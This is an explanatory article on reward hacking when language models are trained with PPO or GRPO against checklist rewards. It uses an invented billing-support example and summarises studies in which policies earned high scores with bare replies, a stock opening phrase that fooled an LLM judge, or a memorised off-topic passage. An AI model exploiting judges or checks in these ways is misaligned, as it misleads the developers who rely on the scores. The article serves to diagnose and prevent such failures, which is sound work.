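# Reward hacking in PPO text generation: short outputs that pass a checklist but lose the target style

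## How policy optimisation against a checklist works

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, so that it can continue any passage, and then fine-tune it on example answers, so that it replies to requests in a particular manner. Many then add reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, each response receives a score, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring responses more probable. Researchers call the model in this setting a *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over the responses it could give to a prompt.

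Answers in mathematics or programming can be scored against an answer key or a set of tests. Support emails and medical advice have no answer key, so they are often scored against a *checklist*, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria (papers also call it a rubric). A *judge*, usually a second language model, decides which criteria each response meets. A policy trained this way can settle on a few bare sentences that meet every criterion but no longer resemble the style the developers wanted. Training does not always shorten outputs. They grew much longer in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), while the mean length fell by a third in one run in *Autorubric* (2026).

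### Turning a checklist into a reward

A response meets a *presence criterion* by containing something, such as a next step for the customer, and an *absence criterion* by avoiding something, such as jargon. For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, the judge returns a verdict $v_k = 1$ if it finds property *k* in the response and $v_k = 0$ if it does not. Each criterion has a positive weight $w_k$. The reward is

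$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{presence}} w_k v_k+\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{absence}} w_k(1-v_k)}{\sum_k w_k},$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. Mahmoud and colleagues use the same formula in other notation: they give absence criteria a negative weight and take its absolute value. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) has the same sign convention. With equal weights the reward is simply the fraction of criteria passed, as in *RubricArmor* (2026).

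The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. A firm wants a model to write support replies like the ones its staff write. Its checklist has three presence criteria (the reply names the problem, gives a next step, closes politely) and two absence criteria (no unsupported claim, no jargon), all with equal weight. The judge has the customer's message and account record in front of it. Staff replies run to about ten sentences. One customer writes in because two charges have appeared on her May bill, and a member of staff answers:

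> Hi Dana, thanks for writing, and sorry about the nasty surprise on your statement. You were charged both £18 and £24 on 3 May because you changed your plan that morning and our system billed you for the old plan as well as the new one. The £24 is correct, and I've just refunded the £18. Your bank will probably take three to five working days to show the refund, and some banks list it under the date of the original charge. Your account will work as normal in the meantime. If the money hasn't arrived by next Friday, you can reply to this email and it will come straight to me. I've also left a note on your account so that nobody asks you to explain this again. I hope you enjoy the new plan.

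After some weeks of training, the policy answers the same message like this:

> Your May bill shows two charges. Please check your bank statement again in five working days. Thank you for contacting us.

Both replies name the problem, give a next step and close politely. Neither has jargon or a claim that the record fails to support. Both score 5/5. The second leaves out the cause, the refund, the correct amount and anything that sounds like a person, and the checklist has no line for any of these. The longer reply also has no way of scoring more than 1, though it could easily have scored less. One "prorated" would have brought it down to 0.8. (An empty reply would get 0.4, since it avoids both forbidden things, which is where the arithmetic of length starts.)

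### One PPO update

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the algorithm that uses such scores to update the model. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designing it for general reinforcement learning and testing it on simulated robots and Atari games. The most practical guide to using PPO on text is *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* by Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), who reproduced an early OpenAI experiment on summarising Reddit posts. The settings below are theirs unless another source is cited. Their scores came from a learned reward model, but a checklist score can be used in its place.

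To start an update, the current policy, called the old policy in the formulas, generates responses to a batch of 512 prompts. It generates each response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The judge then scores each finished response, and the last token receives the whole score.

Every token also carries a charge for drift. The developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the *reference model*, and compare the two models' probabilities at each step. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes the resulting reward per token in a form that comes, for a checklist, to

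$$r_t=R(x,y)\,[t=T]-\beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid h_t)\big).$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $h_t$ is the prompt together with the tokens before $y_t$, and *T* is the position of the last token, so $[t=T]$ is 1 at the last token and 0 everywhere else. The difference between the two logarithms, summed over each response and averaged over many responses, gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The term is therefore called the *KL penalty*, and β is its strength.

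At β = 0.05, meeting one more criterion out of five, worth 0.2, offsets the penalty for a divergence of 4. Suppose that 2% of the reference model's replies are already short and pass everything. A policy that produced only those replies, in their original proportions, would have a divergence of −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, and would incur a penalty slightly smaller than the value of one criterion. The penalty is therefore large for inventing a new kind of reply but fairly small for dropping most of the old kinds. Nor does a penalty guarantee good text when the score has no upper limit. Two of Huang and colleagues' smallest models reached divergences of about 50 and 85 and still came out ahead on penalised reward, although their summaries ran words together without spaces. GPT-3.5, acting as an outside judge, preferred these models' summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

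Next come the *advantages*. A score of 0.8 may be good for a hard complaint and poor for an easy one, so PPO trains a second network, the value model, to estimate from the prompt and the text so far how much reward is still to come. Write that estimate as $V(s_t)$, where $s_t$ is everything up to token *t*. The advantage of a token is a fading sum of surprises:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{j\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^j\,\delta_{t+j},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

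Each δ measures how much the expected reward rose or fell with one more token. Huang and colleagues set γ to 1 and λ to 0.95, so each δ counts for less the further ahead it is. If the value model predicts a score of 0.85 for Dana's message, and we ignore the KL penalty, the three-sentence reply scores 1 and ends 0.15 above the prediction. A ten-sentence draft with one claim that the record does not support scores 0.8 and ends 0.05 below. The value model may learn to attribute some of that shortfall to the sentence with the unsupported claim. Until it does, the shortfall also counts against the good sentences.

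The last step changes the policy. For each token, let $\rho_t(\theta)$ be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises

$$L(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],$$

where clip holds the ratio within the stated limits and ε is usually 0.2. The ratio starts at 1. If a token has a positive advantage, raising its probability improves the objective until the ratio reaches 1.2, and after that there is nothing more to gain. For a negative advantage the gain from lowering the probability stops at 0.8. The minimum makes the clipping one-sided: when a token's probability has moved the wrong way, the unclipped term applies and the incentive to undo the move stays in full. Schulman and colleagues clipped for the sake of stability. On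 seven simulated-robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82 and the same objective without clipping or penalty averaged −0.39.

Clipping limits the size of each policy update but doesn't control where repeated updates lead. A token with probability 0.10 can rise to about 0.12 in one update. The policy then samples again, the ratio resets to 1, and ten updates at the limit would raise the same token's probability to 0.62. Over a long run, only the KL penalty penalises the total distance the policy has moved.

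### GRPO, the variant behind most recent evidence

*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipped objective but removes the value model. This saves considerable memory and computation, because the value model is typically about as large as the policy. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four responses with scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 get advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that the standard version of GRPO also puts the KL term directly in the loss, whereas PPO subtracts it from the reward. If every response in a group has the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from their scores. *Expert-Guided Rubrics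 as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that, under a sparse reward, every response scored zero in 18.34% of groups.

Most of the recent checklist experiments use GRPO. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists 19 methods, of which nine train with GRPO or an extension of it and four with PPO or an extension. The reward is the same under both algorithms, so findings about checklists and judges should carry over to PPO reasonably well. Findings about the optimiser need more care. So do findings that depend on the KL penalty, because some GRPO runs, including those in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, have no effective penalty.

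### What reward hacking is, and where it gets in

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward while moving away from what the reward was meant to stand for. A policy isn't reward hacking if it learns to write shorter replies that serve customers just as well, or if bad training lowers both its score and the quality of its replies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a true objective $r^*$, which nobody can compute, from a stand-in $\tilde r$, which the algorithm maximises. Hacking occurs when training shifts probability towards outputs with a high $\tilde r$ and a worse $r^*$. The paper also points out that many different behaviours get the same stand-in score, and that strong optimisation drifts towards whichever of them is easiest to produce. Dana's two replies are an example of different behaviours with the same score.

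Experimenters cannot measure $r^*$ directly, so they use a better judge in its place. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical checklists. Every 20 steps they graded it on a separate benchmark with both the training judge and a stronger one. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240 the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's kept rising to 72%. Generosity in the training judge cannot explain this divergence, because it would only have raised that judge's own scores by a constant.

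The checklist itself can be at fault when a response meets every criterion but the criteria leave out something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues isolated this case in a GRPO run on medical questions with an accurate training judge. When three frontier models compared answers using the checklist, they preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the checklist, the same models preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained answers were more complete but also wordier and less accurate, so the gap in this checklist rewarded length. The gap in the support firm's checklist, by contrast, does nothing to stop answers getting shorter. Most of the literature considers the first kind of gap. Shan and Shao's catalogue of reward hacking includes padded answers but not bare ones, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) routinely deducts up to half a point for very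 long responses during training.

A separate problem is a judge that passes responses it should fail, which might happen if it accepts "We are looking into it" as a next step. In another of their medical runs, Mahmoud and colleagues used the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and had the three frontier models check the criteria that the policy had newly begun to pass. All three rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% later. The choice of judge may also affect length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared GRPO runs under different judges and combinations of judges. Responses stayed short throughout training when Gemini was the judge, but not in the other runs.

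The optimiser is the third possible cause of short outputs, and the easiest to overlook. Huang and colleagues ran PPO with and without reward whitening, an optional step that rescales the rewards in each small batch by their standard deviation. With whitening, the summaries were shorter and won fewer comparisons, though the scoring method was the same. Whether this counts as reward hacking is debatable, because rescaling can shorten text even when the reward has no gap for the policy to exploit. The distinction matters in practice because rewriting the checklist will not fix a fault in the optimiser.

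The judge makes no mistake in the invented example, so the checklist itself is incomplete. But both replies get full marks, so their scores don't push the policy towards the short one. Something else must, either the points that longer drafts occasionally lose or the way the algorithm assigns credit.

### Why a score for each reply misses the style

For a given prompt, the quantity that training maximises (before the KL penalty) is

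$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,R(x,y),$$

an average of scores that the judge gave to replies one at a time. Take a policy that writes the way the staff do and always passes, and replace its replies by the three-sentence one, first in a tenth of cases, then in half, then in all. *J* stays at 1 the whole way.

Another criterion, such as a minimum length or "sounds like our staff", would catch some bad replies and may well be worth adding, but it cannot restore the staff's mixture of brief and longer replies. Suppose that staff would answer a certain message briefly one time in ten. Any fixed bonus or deduction for brevity makes *J* rise or fall in a straight line with the share of brief replies, so the best share is none or all, not a tenth. A brief reply is fine in itself, but the target style is lost when brief replies come too often and are too alike.

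Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) made the same distinction with a different example in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. Requiring every text to be about sport is a *pointwise* condition, which a reader can check on each text alone. Rewards for individual outputs cannot enforce the *distributional* condition that half of the texts mention a female character. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal test: a reward for a set of responses is truly a property of the set only if no per-response score, fixed independently of the policy, has the same expected value. Resemblance to the staff's writing as a whole passes that test, so measuring it requires comparing two samples of text, as MAUVE does.

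The KL penalty is the one part of the PPO objective that depends on the whole distribution of replies. It grows as the policy narrows, even if every reply is faultless. However, it only keeps the policy close to the reference model. If the firm fine-tuned that model on a good set of staff replies before reinforcement learning, the penalty helps preserve something close to the staff's style. If the firm started from a general-purpose assistant, no term in the objective is tied to the staff's writing.

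## Checking whether a checklist rewards short answers

Dana's two replies both score 5/5, so comparing them does not show which length the checklist favours. That depends on how often replies of each length lose points. A developer can estimate this before training, first on paper and then by grading a few hundred edited replies.

### What one more sentence is worth

Suppose that every sentence in a support reply has a 3% chance of making an unsupported claim and a 3% chance of containing jargon. Suppose also that three sentences are enough to name the problem, give a next step and close politely. A reply of *n* sentences (three or more) then avoids each fault with probability $0.97^n$, and its expected reward is

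$$\mathbb E[R]=\frac{3+2\cdot 0.97^{\,n}}{5}.$$

This comes to 0.965 at three sentences and 0.895 at ten. Writing at the staff's usual length lowers the value by 0.07, even though nearly every sentence is harmless.

The checklist rewards longer answers instead of shorter ones if it keeps the two absence criteria but replaces the three presence criteria with ten. Each of the ten needs its own sentence, covering details such as the cause of the double charge, the amount of the refund and the date it should arrive. Three sentences can meet only three of these criteria, so their expected reward is 0.40, compared with 0.96 for ten sentences. The risk in each sentence is the same as before.

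| Sentences | Expected reward, three presence criteria | Expected reward, ten presence criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.245 |
| 3 | 0.965 | 0.402 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.560 |
| 10 | 0.895 | 0.956 |
| 15 | 0.853 | 0.939 |

Both columns rise until the presence criteria run out and then fall slowly. To put this generally, let $w_P$ and $w_A$ be the shares of the total weight on presence and absence criteria, $p(n)$ the expected share of the presence weight that *n* sentences earn, and *q* the chance that a sentence breaks a given absence criterion. One more sentence changes the expected reward by

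$$w_P\,[\,p(n+1)-p(n)\,]\;-\;w_A\,q\,(1-q)^n.$$

A checklist rewards longer replies as long as the next sentence is likely to earn more weight from presence criteria than it puts at risk. Once the reply has met all the presence criteria, another sentence can lower the score but not raise it, so the checklist rewards stopping.

The split of weights is therefore a poor guide on its own to whether a checklist rewards short answers. The support firm's checklist has 60% of its weight on presence and still favours three sentences, because three sentences are enough to earn all of that weight. A small benefit from a fourth sentence would cancel this preference. Adding the sentence puts about 0.011 at risk and a criterion is worth 0.2, so a 5.5% chance of meeting a criterion that would otherwise fail is enough to offset the risk. If the judge often fails to recognise the polite close in a very short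 reply, the checklist may not favour short replies at all.

This arithmetic assumes that every sentence has the same risk of a fault, that one fault loses all credit for the criterion, and that the judge scores correctly. None of these assumptions holds exactly in real training runs.

### When most of the weight is on presence

Mahmoud and colleagues studied ten-criterion checklists. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own checklist. They trained twice in each domain, first with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and then with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, and kept the other settings the same. A panel of three frontier models graded the results. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both domains, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

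Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 checklist criteria from 500 prompts. Presence criteria held 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. Almost half of the weight was on specific assertions, for example that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. All the criteria had positive weights, even those such as "does not fabricate any eligibility criteria". Developers therefore have to sort criteria by meaning, because counting only negative weights would have found no absence criteria here.

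The untrained model earned only 27.6% of the presence weight, so it had much to gain by writing more. If each sentence carried the 3% risk from the support example, it would need to raise that share by only 0.3 percentage points to offset that risk, compared with 1.8 for a fourth sentence on the support checklist. The rule predicts longer answers, and in the medical run with the stronger judge, answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters while the share of presence weight earned rose to 42.5%. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training and found that length had a correlation of 0.53 with presence scores and none with absence scores.

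The absence score fell only from 51.6% to 49.6% while the answers nearly tripled in length, much less than the arithmetic predicts. If all the absence criteria were alike and every sentence were equally likely to break one, the score would have dropped to about 16%. The policy may have learned to avoid some faults. Many absence criteria also forbid one particular thing, and extra text on other subjects can't break those. Assuming a flat risk per sentence can therefore greatly overstate how much length lowers the score, so it is better to measure the effect.

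In this run, the panel preferred the trained policy when it graded with the checklist and the original model when it graded without it. Without the checklist, scores on seven-point scales rose by 1.07 for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality.

These results support the rule for cases where presence criteria carry a lot of weight and most of that weight is still unearned. They are not direct evidence that a checklist can make answers shrink to a few sentences, because the outputs grew and no run started with its presence criteria met. Mahmoud and colleagues also describe their analysis as correlational. They trained once per setting and never varied the balance of criteria, so the growth could have other causes.

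With GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, the share of newly passed criteria that the whole panel rejected rose in both medicine and science, going from 63% to 75% in science. With the other judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise under GPT-4o-mini.

The 53,447 wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. The judge had accepted one part of a criterion that required several, treated an implied point as stated, or matched the general topic instead of the exact claim. In these runs, medical answers grew 4.1-fold with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 2.8-fold with GPT-OSS-120B, even though each of these mistakes lets a policy earn a presence criterion with less text. Loose matching may have lengthened answers by giving each extra paragraph a better chance of earning credit.

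Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge, the *self-internalisation gap*. They put the checklist into the policy's own instructions and sampled ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then computed the average log-probability per token of those responses twice, with the checklist still in view ($\ell^{\text{cond}}$) and with only the prompt ($\ell^{\text{prompt}}$). The gap is

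$$\Delta=\text{mean}\big(\ell^{\text{prompt}}-\ell^{\text{cond}}\big).$$

The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy's outputs without the checklist become more like its outputs with it. Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. It peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score, whereas the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end and so didn't indicate when to stop training.

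The gap helps catch a bad judge but not a bad checklist. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the gap kept closing until training ended, but the panel, which graded without the checklist, still preferred the original model. If a checklist favours bare replies, a policy could close the gap by writing them.

### When the reward only penalises faults

The opposite extreme is a reward with no presence criteria. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO. A response scored 1 if a verifier found no contradiction with retrieved web documents, and 0 otherwise. An empty answer would score 1, so the rule predicts shorter outputs. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6.

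This is the best support for the rule when answers get shorter, but the model didn't collapse. The number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly dropped false claims. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, fell only from 54.7% to 53.9%. The answers became brief and uninformative when Chen and colleagues weakened the KL penalty.

A reward for accuracy does not necessarily shorten text if it is based on a proportion. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports an experiment that rewarded only factual precision, the share of claims that are correct. Precision rose by 24.7 percentage points, and the number of supported facts also rose. Adding one safe truth to an answer with eight correct claims out of ten raises its precision from 80% to 82%, but could never help under an all-or-nothing criterion. The added facts were not always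 relevant, and the trained model won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original. Before calculating whether a checklist rewards short answers, a developer should check whether "no unsupported claim" means none at all or only a small share.

Mixed checklists can also leave answers shorter. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO with 29 general principles distilled from physicians' criteria, adding a point for each desirable property and subtracting one for each undesirable property. Response length did not increase, and in some settings it fell, possibly because general principles, such as staying faithful to the laboratory results, don't each need their own sentence. The scoring convention makes no difference, because with equal weights this reward and the support firm's differ by a constant for any given prompt. An empty reply, for example, gets 0 under this scheme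 and 0.4 under the firm's.

How the risk of a fault grows with length depends on the task. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at several lengths and checked each fact against Wikipedia and, where necessary, Google results. About 94.5% of the facts were correct at 100 words and 90.5% at 500. One error made the next fact only slightly more likely to be wrong, and planting a false birth date in the first sentence did not make the rest of the biography less accurate. Accuracy fell mainly because the model used up the facts it could recall reliably. A support policy might also become less accurate once it has used everything in the account record, and a flat 3% would then understate the risk in its later sentences.

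In long answers, further errors can also stop affecting the score. The biographies contained about 60 facts after the opening sentence, and roughly 91% were correct. If errors are independent, only about 0.3% of such texts would have none. A yes-or-no criterion would fail almost every one, and an error in a sixty-first fact could not lower the score of a text that had already failed. The incentive to write less is therefore strongest where replies are short and mostly free of errors already, as support replies are.

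### Editing replies to see what earns points

Estimates of *p* and *q* are guesses until someone grades real text. The audit in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* takes an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, changes each answer in one specified way, and records the change in reward on a scale where 100 is full marks.

| Edit to the answer | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 |
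| Meet one criterion in part | +2.2 |
| Paraphrase, keeping the meaning | +1.1 |
| Add an unwarranted high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

The paraphrase is the control: it changes nothing of substance, so score shifts of about one point are noise. Naming a checklist item clearly raises the score, but deleting the most important advice does not detectably lower it. We would expect a policy trained on this reward to add material, and after GRPO training the answers were nearly four times as long.

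The same audit in other domains shows how far such a forecast goes. Adding correct material that nobody had asked for raised the reward by 22.7 points in medicine, 18.9 in writing, 17.9 in dialogue and 10.8 in science. Trained policies then scored lower than the untrained model on a separate measure of appropriateness in three of these domains, but 16 points higher in writing. The audit can reveal what a policy has an incentive to write, but readers may or may not like the result. (The paper's remedy is to regroup the criteria, and *Eat Your Precision* (2026) adds a reward for precision; both come up again under repairs.)

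For a checklist that may favour short answers, the edit to try is deletion. Take the staff's reply to Dana, which has eight sentences. The opening apology can go without affecting the score. So can the sentence about the refund, the one about the bank's delay, the assurance that the account still works and the note for colleagues. Three sentences remain:

> We charged you £18 and £24 on 3 May because you changed your plan that morning and our system billed you for both the old plan and the new one. If the money hasn't arrived by next Friday, you can reply to this email and it will come straight to me. I hope you enjoy the new plan.

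This still scores 5/5, although Dana no longer learns that there is a refund and "the money" refers to nothing. Deleting any of the three remaining sentences lowers the score to 4/5. So five of the staff's eight sentences can be deleted without lowering the score, and those five are a good place to look for missing criteria.

To run this on a few hundred replies, a developer would repeatedly delete from each reply the sentence whose removal lowers the score least, and stop when every further deletion would lower it by more than a paraphrase does. The developer must not choose sentences at random, because a policy under training can learn which ones to keep. A random deletion from Dana's reply has a three-in-eight chance of removing something the checklist requires, so it lowers the score by 0.075 on average, which would make the checklist wrongly appear to favour long replies. The procedure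 picks the best of several noisy grades at each step, so the developer should also grade the final version afresh.

The sample should include the reference model's replies as well as the staff's, since training starts from the reference model. If trimming the replies leaves the score unchanged, the checklist gives no credit for the deleted text. If trimming raises the average score because the deleted sentences violated criteria that require something to be absent, the checklist rewards the shorter version.

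A score can also survive deletion because the judge gives credit for content that is no longer there. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 remove everything that met the criterion, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When Fan and Yoon instead removed the general statements and kept the required content, the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. With judges like these, a deletion audit would make almost any checklist look as if it favoured short answers. The unearned credit affects the policy in the same way whether the checklist or the judge causes it. To test the judge, a person can mark the sentence that meets each presence criterion in a few dozen replies, delete it and check that the judge withdraws the point.

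A check that takes less work is to ask a model for concise, ordinary and detailed replies to the same prompts and grade them all. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports this test for two models on 406 clinical scenarios. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew from about 506 characters in the concise setting to 1,905 in the detailed one, and Qwen3.8-Max's grew from about 824 to 2,519. Both models' scores rose with length. For the support firm, concise replies that scored as well as detailed ones would be a warning. The test is less precise than deletion because an instruction to be brief changes what a model includes as well as how much it writes.

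Correlating length with score across existing replies is even quicker, but the result is easy to misread. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question scored higher under all six judges, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. They scored higher because they met more criteria, and a wordier style did not raise scores. One group of answer sheets averaged about 230 characters per answer and another about 520, but their mean scores were almost equal, at 0.875 and 0.868. Pooling different prompts can also mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues found that it hid the link between higher checklist scores and more false claims, because hard prompts had both low scores and many errors. Comparing edited versions of the same reply avoids both problems.

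## Training runs in which outputs became short

A deletion audit estimates what a policy has an incentive to write, while a few published training runs show what policies wrote when short text earned high scores. None involved support emails. Most come from mathematics, where the reward depends largely on the final answer, so they are better evidence of how outputs shrink than of how a style gets lost. The causes also differed. Some judges accepted answers with no content, one reward included a criterion that a bare number could meet, and one training problem rewarded a lucky guess.

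### Judges that credited missing content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the most extreme collapse in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with REINFORCE, an algorithm older than PPO that makes a response more probable in proportion to its reward and needs no value model. The judge, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the correct answer and the policy's response, and returned yes or no. In effect, this was a checklist with one item, whether the response contained the correct answer.

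Response length dropped below 30 tokens, although the limit was 1,024, and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. In 94% of cases it wrote only the same short phrase announcing that reasoning would follow. Nearly all the other outputs were promises to solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of these outputs correct.

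The run did have a KL penalty, with β = 0.01, but a pass was worth as much as the penalty for a divergence of 100. Suppose that the starting model would write the opening phrase and then stop once in a billion responses. A policy that wrote nothing else would have a divergence of −ln 10⁻⁹, or about 21, and a penalty of 0.21. If 90% of its outputs passed, it would keep a score of 0.69, which beats staying at the starting model and answering two thirds of the questions correctly. (The run also normalised its rewards, which changes the exact figures.)

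Short outputs can also mean that the policy has changed little from the reference model. In the GRPO runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, answers stayed short under stronger KL penalties. Recording divergence alongside length therefore helps. If answers are short and divergence is low, the outputs are probably still much like the reference model's, but if length falls while divergence surges, someone should read them.

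On 500 normal responses, the 72-billion-parameter judge's verdicts agreed with human ones at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhao and colleagues then tested it on ten responses with no content, some of them a single punctuation mark, across five sets of questions. It accepted these responses 67% of the time on average, compared with 15% for GPT-4o and 13% for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

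Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the correct answer with their own solution instead of the policy's. Removing the question from the judge's prompt cut acceptance from 88% to zero on school arithmetic, as this explanation predicts. On a broader set of reasoning questions, however, it fell only from 62% to 50%, so the explanation is probably incomplete. The support firm's judge might make a similar mistake, because it reads the account record alongside the reply and could supply a next step that the reply never gives. (Zhao and colleagues also retrained judges to reject empty openings, which belongs with the repairs.)

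Judge error can also make outputs longer. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems using GRPO with no KL penalty. GPT-OSS-20B graded each solution 0, 0.5 or 1 on a short rubric, with a reference solution for comparison. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, rose to 44% in the first 300 steps. Responses then grew rapidly, the training reward climbed to 1.0 and accuracy fell to 2.4%.

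Tan and colleagues sampled three of the policy's responses to a number theory problem at step 1,000. All three began with 1,500 to 2,000 tokens of relevant work, then switched to the same short, memorised passage, which solved an unrelated exercise about two perpendicular vectors and gave its answer as the final one. The full responses averaged 3,072 tokens, compared with 866 before training and 1,583 for a model trained on a plain check of the final answer.

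Tan and colleagues infer that the judge would give this passage full marks, which fits the training reward of 1.0. The rubric gives 0 to a solution that does not address the problem, so the fault was in how the judge applied it. When they multiplied the rubric grade by a check on the final answer, accuracy did not collapse. As in Zhao and colleagues' run, the judge had looked reliable on ordinary text, agreeing with human graders on 91% of 500 responses from the base model. Such agreement is weak evidence of how the judge will grade the unusual responses that a policy may find during training, so a developer also needs to test it on empty, truncated and off-topic replies.

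### A criterion that bare digits could meet

Le, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under 1 Billion*, studied very small models, which often fail to earn any reward for correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and limited responses to 200 tokens. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct, whether it was an integer, and whether the response had the required XML tags around its reasoning and answer.

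In one run, the responses shrank until they were almost entirely digits. The integer reward spiked as length fell, the tag reward stayed flat, and correctness declined. Le and colleagues note that responses in such collapses are sometimes only 10 tokens long.

Le and colleagues describe the integer criterion once as rewarding responses that contain integers and once as ensuring that the output is an integer. The difference matters because a full worked solution also contains integers, so the first version would give the policy no reason to drop the words. Under the second version, a response without tags might pass only if it were a bare number. That would explain the collapse better, although Le and colleagues did not test this. Developers should test a criterion like this on a full answer, a bare answer and an answer with missing formatting before they train on it.

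Of the runs in which outputs became short, this one is the closest to a checklist with several items. However, the digits passed one check and mostly failed the other two, while Dana's three-sentence reply in the support firm's case passes every check. The starting model solved only 28% of the GSM8K test problems, so correctness was hard to improve, and the integer check offered an easier reward. A model can also gain on an easier reward but not on correctness without its outputs becoming much shorter. With the same three rewards, Falcon3-1B-Instruct quickly earned more for format while correctness did not improve, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 32.9% to 10.9%.

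Some further evidence suggests that the integer reward caused the collapse. Le and colleagues also trained the half-billion-parameter model without this reward on AI-MO, a harder set of mathematics problems whose answers are not always integers, and the standard GRPO run did not collapse. However, they also changed the other format rewards, the length limit and the number of passes through the data, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

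A second reward scheme in the same paper included a term based on response length. On GSM8K, the model soon wrote up to the token limit, and none of the scheme's rewards rose. On AI-MO, the same scheme made responses collapse to a very short length. A length term therefore does not guarantee that length will stay in a sensible range, and the direction in which it moves can be hard to predict.

Averaging over runs can also hide a collapse. Over three random seeds, the standard runs on GSM8K finished with a mean accuracy of 27.5%, almost exactly where the model had started, but the standard deviation was 6.3 percentage points, so the individual runs ended with quite different accuracies.

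### A training problem that rewarded guessing

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) contains the most detailed record of outputs becoming shorter. The experiment used GRPO to train a mathematics model repeatedly on one geometry problem. The task is to find an angle, and a proper solution needs a pair of parallel lines, a labelled angle of 130° and a right angle. The reward depended only on the final answer, so one response that gave the correct number with no working received full marks.

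Average response length fell from 510.7 tokens at the first step to 45.7 by step 58, with most of the drop in the first 20 steps. Outputs changed from multi-step solutions to bare answers. Accuracy fell later, from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of competition-style problems, and from 30.7% to 21.9% on OlympiadBench.

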